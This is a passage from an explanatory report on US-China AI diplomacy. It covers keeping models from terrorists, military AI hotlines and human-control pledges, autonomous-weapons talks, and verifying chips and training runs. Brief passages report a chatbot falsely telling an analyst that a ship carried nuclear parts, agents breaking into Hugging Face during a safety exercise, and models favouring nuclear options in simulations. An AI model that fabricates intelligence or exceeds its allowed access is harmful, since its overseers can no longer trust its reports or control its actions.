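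The delay suggests that a common enemy doesn't make agreement quick, though six months is too short a time in diplomacy to show that the idea has failed. Agreement may take longer here because keeping models from terrorists requires each government to decide what its own companies must do, while a general statement about human involvement can leave the details open.

### Non-proliferation plus norms of use

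Keeping powerful AI from terrorists may be easier if fewer states have it. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen (an invented figure). The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 6% with three holders and about 45% with thirty.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) considers an arrangement of this kind, called NPT+, which combines non-proliferation with norms on how states may use the technology. It is modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them for the time being, and all other parties give up the right to acquire them. In return, those parties get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. Norms of use, above all the strong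 expectation that nobody will use nuclear weapons, add some restraint on the states that have them.

The same bargain for AI might let the United States, China and perhaps a few others train the most powerful models, while all other countries agreed not to. In return, the countries with these models could run services that let the others use them, help the others defend their networks and hospitals, and commit to not using their AI in certain ways.

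Emery-Xu and colleagues favor NPT+ partly because they see problems with the alternatives. They think rules below the national level are too weak when harmful conduct is very profitable, and national standards are less viable when countries compete by lowering them. Restricting AI development and having inspectors verify compliance would address more risks, but the technical obstacles to verification may have no solution. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. An international monopoly on advanced AI would need less invasive monitoring, but states might lose some sovereignty. They see non-proliferation combined with norms of use as the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent.

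They stop short of recommending it, saying that it is too soon to tell which arrangement is most feasible and that a non-proliferation regime may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. One reason is that a thief can copy a model's weights, whereas a state that wants a bomb needs nuclear material and large facilities to produce it. Powerful states have accepted nuclear non-proliferation because it lets them keep the weapons they have, and this precedent also favours NPT+.

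### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights so others can run the models on their own computers. No government can recall those copies, and users can often remove the built-in safeguards. *The Essential Convergence* acknowledges that open releases limit what rules on developers can achieve, because models reach markets far beyond the country that regulates their makers. A protocol between the United States and China would have little effect on models already online and would not bind developers in other countries.

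Supporters can reply that later models will be more dangerous than those already available. If a dangerous ability would otherwise reach the public immediately, even a one-year delay gives defenders time to prepare. This argument is most convincing for cyberattacks. AsiaOne reported that after Mythos appeared, the US Treasury worked with the eleven largest banks to repair their software and planned to do the same with smaller ones. Rivals have the most reason to cooperate against new pathogens, but a short delay helps least there because defences usually take longer to build. A government can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update.

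### States that want the same abilities

Governments may want to deny criminals an ability that governments themselves intend to use. GCSP cites findings by government intelligence teams that hostile states have already used advanced models to automate cyberattacks. A state that employs private hackers, or tolerates gangs that attack only foreigners, has a reason to define "non-state actor" narrowly. Rival states could leave their own operations out of the agreement and still cooperate against ordinary criminals, but they would then have to agree on who was behind each attack, which is often disputed.

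Biological weapons are a better subject in this respect. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop them, so those states have formally given up the weapons they would be trying to keep from terrorists. But the convention has no inspection body, and governments can't easily tell whether others are complying. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Trump said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust.

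Software might help by searching trade records, publications and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. But illegal laboratories are rare, so false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose five of 10,000 laboratories are illegal, and a system flags 90% of the illegal ones and 1% of the rest. It would flag about 104 laboratories, four or five of them illegal. Someone would still have to visit them all, and the convention's parties would first have to agree on who could go and what they could see. A terrorist group might also work somewhere that appears in none of the records.

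### Who keeps the technology

An agreement that lets a few states keep the most powerful AI would probably cause resentment elsewhere, even if it were meant to stop terrorists. A country could lose more by giving up advanced AI than by giving up nuclear weapons, because AI has far more civilian uses. Access through a foreign service would partly solve this, but the supplier could later withdraw it. Trump gave other countries some reason to worry when he said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains that month, a Chinese spokesperson said, according to VOA, that Beijing opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

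Waslekar's team propose a way for excluded countries to gain influence, which they call demand-side governance. Countries that import AI can set safety conditions for any system sold in their markets, and they can bargain using government contracts, infrastructure, investment or minerals. This could give India or Brazil a real say in how companies test their products. It is less useful against terrorists, who don't need anyone's permission to run a stolen or downloaded model. Buyers would have to put pressure on developers before release to keep terrorists from getting the models.

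American officials have given critics good reason to charge that leading states would use such an agreement to protect their advantage. In the May interview, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that he doubted there would be talks if China were ahead. He also spoke of putting "US values" into best practices, then spreading them to the world. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

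A rule that keeps a dangerous model from terrorists still protects people in excluded countries, even if the government that proposed it also wanted to stay ahead. It is fairer to judge a protocol by whether it restricts the leading states' own companies as well as everyone else's. A protocol that required both governments to test and secure the models made on their territory would meet that standard. For now, the American framework for testing models before release is voluntary for developers.

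## The case for starting with military decisions and warning channels

The United States and China have agreed on more about military AI than about terrorists, at least in words. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2026, by the American account, they extended the idea to all major military action. Supporters of starting here think two governments can race for better AI and still both want to avoid an accidental war, since it would hurt both of them, whoever is ahead.

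### Why rivals in a race would want to warn each other

Erica Lonergan, a scholar of international security, makes this case in an article for War on the Rocks (2026). She considers arms control for AI unlikely for now because cheating would be hard to detect, governments don't want to disclose what their systems can do, and nobody knows how much military advantage AI will bring. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and she thinks great powers have little interest in new treaties of that kind. She instead favors confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities.

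AI could help start a war even if no government let a machine launch a missile. Officers may use it to analyse intelligence, warn of an attack or suggest responses, and a leader can mistake an error at any of those stages for a fact. Lonergan cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises.

Something close to this may have happened in the spring of 2026. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article that retells a CNN investigation, describes how an analyst at US special operations command used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the American conflict with Iran. The chatbot reported that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied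 on four sources. The Pentagon declined to respond, and a Chinese spokesperson said they did not know about the matter.

An American caught that error, so the case is more direct evidence for human checks than for a hotline. A call to Beijing would have helped only if American commanders had been willing to ask about the ship before boarding it and to believe the answer.

How far a government should believe a rival's explanation for an alarm depends on how easily a guilty government could give the same one. Suppose that in a tense week a leader puts the chance of an attack at 1%. Her warning system detects 99% of real attacks, but it also raises an alarm 2% of the time when there is no attack. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is one in three. She calls the other capital. An innocent government has a 90% chance of giving her a convincing explanation, perhaps by sharing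 records of a malfunction, and a guilty one has a 20% chance of faking it. If she hears a convincing explanation, the chance of an attack drops to 10%. But if a guilty government could fake one 90% of the time, the chance would stay at one in three and she would have learned nothing from the call. Governments that set up a hotline for AI incidents therefore need to work out in advance what evidence they could show each other.

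Governments give up more by promising to keep humans in charge of military decisions than by setting up a hotline, because waiting for human approval takes time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought AI to decide faster than their adversaries. Each side might like the other's commanders to wait for a human while its own do not, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation is probably weaker with nuclear weapons, because a leader whose submarines would survive a surprise attack does not have to respond at once.

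### From a hotline to cyber incidents

The best evidence that a warning channel can take on new subjects comes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders exchanged messages. Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Lonergan traces this step back to the hotline. The centres' permanent staff could send routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, as well as urgent messages. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents.

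That extension was widening in the strict sense, since two states took a channel built for nuclear risks and used it for a different technology. It came fifty years after the hotline and added little depth, because neither government gave up any ability to attack the other's computers, and neither could check what the other reported. On 31 October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about interference in the American election, months after stolen emails had begun appearing online.

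It is also hard to know how much the hotline contributed to what came later. By 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was leading the Soviet Union and the two countries were close to a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so they might well have set up the centres without the hotline. The cyber extension is better evidence, because officials in 2013 plainly used the existing centres instead of creating a new body.

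Lonergan acknowledges that confidence-building measures often lack verification and enforcement, and that a government can easily abandon them because they are voluntary. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of political commitments between Western and Soviet-bloc states, grew through several rounds of renegotiation into the Vienna Document of 2011, under which governments share information about their armed forces. Russia stopped sharing its information in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Such measures are also unlikely to deter a government that has decided to attack, and diplomats may come to value the negotiations for their own sake. Lonergan still thinks a well-designed channel is often better than none. Once rivals have a routine, a sudden break from it can also serve as an early warning.

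### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi discussed its dangers in California. The talks failed. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic, then turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. The delegations were also badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials.

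In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the wording is narrower. Under the statement, an officer could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, as long as a person made the final decision.

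In Lima the two governments agreed on a first subject, but their statement added no duty to report anything and no means of checking. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement was shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. That may be why it was possible. It did not cover chips or the race for better models, the issues on which the Geneva talks had failed.

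### The dialogue and the incident channel, September 2026

The Trump administration at first had little interest in continuing the talks, according to Sullivan. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

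Huxiu suggests that the cargo ship story prompted the next step, because CNN published it on 18 September and negotiators met in New York two days later. Neither government has made that connection. American officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May, so the publicity can at most have hurried them.

China's commerce ministry counts the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue and places the dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. A few days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue, hold another exchange by November, and open a channel for AI incidents. The White House called these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) explains that "super intelligence"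 is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

The agreed subject had widened from a single decision about nuclear weapons to AI incidents of every kind. How much wider it had become depends on what counts as an incident, which the governments hadn't said. Experts who spoke to VOA gave different examples. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, described an AI agent breaking into the other country's computer systems, as agents built with OpenAI models had recently done to the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify.

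A government can't warn its rival about an incident that a company has kept quiet, so Triolo thinks each country must first require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the channel. Triolo adds that the channel is more likely to last if each side trusts the other with sensitive information.

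Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted something more binding than a telephone line. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that they hoped to use the November session to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. The piece, carried by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, also raises the question of what should happen when a government fails to report. Such rules would have made reporting a duty. In September the channel was still only an intention, with no agreed way to check compliance.

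Finance and trade officials lead the AI dialogue, while the two militaries are due to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A mistake like the one about the cargo ship is both an AI incident and a military crisis, so each group may leave it to the other unless the governments decide beforehand who handles such cases.

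### The Shenzhen understanding, November 2026

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent's wording, at least, went further. In one sentence to CNBC, quoted by The Straits Times, he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule is broader. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break it, but perhaps not the second.

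It is equally unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech news analysis *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. If approving the operation is enough, a general could give one order in the morning and a thousand drones could pick targets for the rest of the day.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should together "ensure that AI remains under human control", which sets no specific limit on armed forces. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. If Bessent's account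 is right, the subject widened from nuclear weapons to major military action in general. The understanding still defines no duty, and neither government has a way to check on the other.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". This is equally consistent with the argument that rivals can agree on military matters while they compete and with the possibility that the agreement requires nothing of either country.

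Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with President Putin that day. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985. The American, Chinese and Russian governments had already repeated them together in January 2022, so the declaration did not widen any earlier commitment. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

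The AI dialogue was due to meet again on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as forthcoming. As of 5 December, there appears to be no public report that it took place. The incident channel was not yet operational shortly before the summit.

The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami. It will take place on 14 and 15 December, with deregulation, energy security and new technologies as its main themes, according to the Romanian report *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump has said Xi will come.

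Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. VOA reports that he sees China as near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and that he thinks this makes any cooperation harder. If he is right, the two governments may keep taking up new subjects for some time without accepting further obligations.

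### The humanitarian route

Campaigners and many smaller states have approached military AI through humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight and which weapons they may use. They worry more about machines that kill people without a human decision than about accidental war between great powers. Their main forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governments adopted in 1980.

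The convention's restrictions on weapons are all in its protocols, while its main text explains how states join and how they can add protocols. The original three protocols covered mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and may refuse the rest. Any party can propose a protocol for a type of conventional weapon not already covered. In practice the parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol even though it would have been free to refuse it.

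In 1995 the parties used this procedure to ban blinding lasers, before any army used them widely. The protocol, which came into force in 1998, forbids the parties to use laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to supply them to anyone. It widened the agreement and imposed a real duty, and the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser programme at about the time of the negotiations. But the protocol created no inspections, and it left armies free to use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. Armies gave up little by accepting the ban, because they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy.

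Autonomous weapons are much harder to regulate. A laser built to blind people is an identifiable device, but autonomy may exist only in software. An update could let a drone that used to wait for a human order select its own targets, and no inspector would notice the change by looking at the drone. Armies also expect far more from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers.

The parties decided in 2013 to discuss these weapons, began meeting on them in 2014 and later set up a formal group of government experts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles created no new legal duties. In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to a review conference in 2026.

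On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). According to the article, experts have two years to draft a text, which is slow compared with the pace of AI, and the governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. So far they have expanded the convention's programme of work without changing its law.

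The Science Diplomat reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia has also resisted binding rules. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. The American position seems inconsistent with Bessent's announcement on 20 November, the day before the Geneva decision. If the United States regarded human involvement in major military action as a firm limit, it could have offered to write that limit into a treaty. It may have had other reasons not to, since a promise to one rival is easier to control than a text that more than a hundred states interpret. Still, the contrast is some evidence that American officials saw the Shenzhen understanding as a statement of policy rather than a binding commitment.

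China has been more willing to talk about law. In a joint statement with the Netherlands, it supported multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian report *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* (El Balad). But its earlier proposals at the Geneva talks were narrow. In 2018 it defined the weapons of concern by a list of features that included being impossible to switch off. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would be easy to keep.

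### A treaty without the great powers

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons, including those that target people, and require meaningful human control over the rest. If the need for consensus blocks this treaty in the conventional weapons talks, willing states could negotiate it elsewhere. Governments frustrated with slow or weak results under the convention did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban.

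Many states would be willing to take part. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and only three, including Russia, voted against. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single government could block the start of negotiations there. Supporters also expect a strong treaty to influence states outside it by making the weapons disreputable. The mine ban provides some evidence for this, since the United States did not join but hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades.

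The record since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is less encouraging. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it the following year. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia, which has joined neither treaty.

A treaty that binds only the countries willing to join might still do more to control autonomous weapons than a similar treaty could do to control the largest AI models. Dozens of countries can build or buy armed drones, so a ban that bound most of them would cover many armies that might otherwise use autonomous weapons. But it would not reduce the risk of a false warning in Washington or Beijing.

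## The case for starting with what can be checked: chips and training runs

Neither the United States nor China can tell whether the other is keeping the understandings on military AI, because a rival can't see whether an officer or a program approved a strike. A large training run is harder to hide, since it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses an unusual amount of electricity. Supporters of starting with chips and training runs want the first treaty to cover what inspectors can check, even if other subjects are more dangerous. If states are in a prisoner's dilemma, a rule that nobody can check won't restrain them.

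For now, the physical facts favour this view. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett warns that this could change as smuggled chips accumulate and governments put chips in military sites they won't open to inspection. He thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold, which is a reason to start early.

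### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Rivals may refuse inspections even when both want an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit arms, despite the enormous sums they could save, because inspectors would see too much. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete in their view because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look around. An agreement must give inspectors enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that their state gains a military advantage from what they learn. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states can't reach an agreement.

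In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other may watch it. An agreement without inspections can work only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The right-hand side is a state's temptation to cheat. *λ* is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, *W* is what the state could then expect from a conflict, *V* is what it gets if the agreement collapses, and *k* is the cost of arming. The left-hand side is what the state risks losing by cheating. *S* is the value both states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and *τ* is the chance that the other state's own intelligence services spot an effort that has not yet succeeded. *δ* measures how much the states care about the next period. Inspections raise the chance of detection, but they can also make the inspected state easier to attack.

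A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can rule out an agreement. A state would gain 20 units by cheating undetected and lose 30 if caught, so it will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 40%. Its rival's spies and satellites provide 10%, so inspectors must add 30 percentage points. The agreement is worth 10 units to the state. If every ten points the inspectors add expose secrets worth 2 units, the state loses 6 units and signs. If they expose secrets worth 4 units, it loses 12 and refuses. But if satellites alone provided 30%, inspectors would need to add only ten points, and the state would lose 4 units and sign.

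Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared they would reveal its own weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

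### Twenty-four technologies

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, scored military technologies on two measures:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. They considered physical features, how states develop the technology, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. Low distinguishability means that inspectors need more access.
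- **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. They considered its range of uses and its cost, and scored the military and civilian sides separately. High integration means that the same access reveals more secrets.

They tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution. They left out components, supporting technologies and means of production, and checked their list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies. They scored each high or low using a common set of questions, and wrote case studies of what states tried to negotiate. Some technologies changed over time or had distinct types, so there are 29 cases in four groups:

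| Group | Cases | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, few uses | Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology, 1957–1970 | Limits on intercontinental missiles; a ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Distinguishable, many uses | Sixteen cases, including warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles and artillery | Many limits, which states checked with their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
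| Indistinguishable, few uses | Nuclear and chemical technology; biotechnology before 1953; long-range rockets before 1970; early firearms; hypersonic vehicles | Intrusive inspections of nuclear and chemical sites; a 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons; nothing on the other three |
| Indistinguishable, many uses | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; biotechnology since 1953; space technology since 1970; motor vehicles | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification |

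Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". In this group, catching cheating requires intrusive inspections, but those inspections would reveal more than states can safely disclose.

Their most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed groups. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked for inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Satellites changed in the opposite direction. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and armies and businesses both depended on satellites. Three rounds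 of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, although relations between the superpowers had greatly improved by the last round.

The grouping is less convincing where the scores were mixed. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology got the same scores, because both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe group chemicals with nuclear technology but put biotechnology in the dead zone, because the chemical industry eventually accepted inspections and the biotechnology industry opposed them. That is a reasonable reading of the history, but it uses the negotiations to decide what the theory should have predicted about them. Motor vehicles add little evidence, since few governments have wanted to limit them. The study supports the claim that agreement in the dead zone is impossible less well than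 the claim that these two features make agreement harder.

### Where AI training fits

Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons in the dead zone. They say drones entered it when American regulators issued the first commercial licence in 2006 and civilian models began to resemble military ones. They did not score biological design tools, the AI systems that help scientists design proteins or other molecules. These tools probably belong with biotechnology, because the same software could help make a medicine or a toxin and drug companies would closely guard their work with it.

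They did not score AI training either. They expect military AI in general to fall in the dead zone, because armies and companies will use it almost everywhere and its purpose may be visible only in its code. In a supplementary table, they gave semiconductors and high-performance computers the same scores as the technologies in the dead zone. They left these out of the main study because they are components or means of production, not weapons, and because states had never seriously considered limiting them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it was.

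Others think the largest training runs are easier to control than AI as a whole. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that states probably can't limit AI in general, but argues that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from most civilian work and that no economy would yet depend on its product. Inspectors would also learn less about military AI if such training ran on separate computers.

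If a rule on training runs applies equally to armies and companies, inspectors don't have to tell military from civilian training, only large runs from other computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating part of a declared computation to see whether the result matches, or classifying a chip's work from general measurements of its activity. If these methods worked reliably, large training runs would be closer to warships than to cyber weapons in how easily inspectors could identify them. But the runs would still have many uses, so inspectors could learn much more from a site than whether it complied, and neither method would find a data centre that a government had kept secret.

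### Training runs that states declare but don't cap

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation before starting it. The largest runs would be legal if their owners declared them and allowed monitoring. Daley calls this a deliberately demanding reference case for working out who would have to reveal what, and says a real system would also need other countries that host chips or cloud services.

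National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would receive narrowly defined reports on how these organizations used their chips and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If the reports didn't match the evidence, the body would ask for limited access to the site. Governments would decide in advance what counted as a serious breach and how to respond.

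Such an agreement would give each government warning without requiring either to slow down. Daley thinks both might want this if they expected AI development to continue and doubted that a small lead could become permanent. If a lead could bring lasting dominance, the leading state would rather keep its rival uninformed. His argument therefore depends on a shared interest that may not exist.

The warning must also arrive in time. Suppose the monitors need 30 days to confirm that someone is training a model in secret. If training takes 100 days, governments have 70 days left to respond. With four times as many chips, training might take only 25 days, and the developer could copy the finished model before the monitors confirmed anything. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenges, and agreed penalties.

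He claims that better monitoring can make agreement harder. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. That information could also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, or which buildings are used for secret work. Software that detects cheating more reliably will also find more secrets in the same records, including those collected years earlier.

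In the invented example, each step of access added ten points of detection and lost the inspected state 2 units, and three steps were enough. Suppose better software made each step add 15 points but also let the rival extract secrets worth 6 units. Two steps would now be enough, but the inspected state would lose 12 units, more than the agreement is worth. It would offer less access, and the inspecting state would become more suspicious and ask for more.

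Better satellites don't have this effect, because they reveal the same things about a state whether or not it signs. Daley's argument applies to the extra information that an agreement provides, so the balance depends on how much one government can already learn without the other's help. Governments may already be able to learn quite a lot about large data centres this way.

Domestic politics can make the problem worse. Technical monitoring can establish how large a hidden training run might be, but politicians decide how much of that risk to accept. Opponents of an agreement can cite each remaining way to cheat as proof that monitoring is inadequate, and stricter monitoring then revives fears of spying. In 1963, for example, the United States wanted seven nuclear test inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

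Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that keeps its finding on compliance separate from everything else it collects and lets the inspected state check what inspectors have kept or passed on. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. He also wants experts from both sides to test the equipment together before diplomats settle their positions. Seismologists did this for nuclear tests, and their group's methods later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the work took two decades.

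### Counting the operations in a training run

Daley's agreement needs a compute threshold to separate the training runs states must declare from those they can ignore. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that negotiators could set it as a total number of operations or as a processing speed, and must also say which types of chip count. A threshold for total operations applies to a training run, while a threshold for speed applies to the cluster that could carry it out.

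Engineers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Training takes about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve that prediction.

A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 60% of a threshold of 10²⁶. If the developer doubles the tokens to 40 trillion, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the developer must declare the run. The rule covers only the main stage of training. Developers often train a model further by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers, so a treaty would need to specify how to count that training.

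Inspectors could compare the declared total with the size of the site. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. A company with 2,000 such chips would need almost four years. Inspectors can therefore look for clusters big enough to reach the threshold, at least while training needs large clusters. Developers may, however, learn to spread a run across many sites, each too small to attract attention.

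Several governments already use thresholds of about this size. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. GCSP reports that South Korea uses roughly 10²⁶ as one of several tests, that a Chinese standards framework has a special tier near that level, and that a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a comparable threshold.

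The Strategic Foresight Group would build on this with an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with evidence that a model's abilities go well beyond those of earlier models. Governments would review the band as algorithms improve, and use it only against the four extreme risks in the group's report. ICT4Peace (2026) similarly proposes binding rules only for systems above a threshold of computation and capability. Its precedent is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left other banking rules to each country.

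A range of thresholds shows roughly where governments might agree, but a treaty must make clear whether it covers a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Adding a capability test makes the rule fairer to developers of large but harmless models, but harder to apply in advance. Developers can count a run's operations before training starts, but they can't test a model's abilities until at least some training has been done. A duty to declare runs in advance would therefore have to rely mainly on computation.

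### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an improvement of roughly two to six times a year, and Barnett gives estimates from three to 60 times. If an ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, these rates imply the following:

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
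|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
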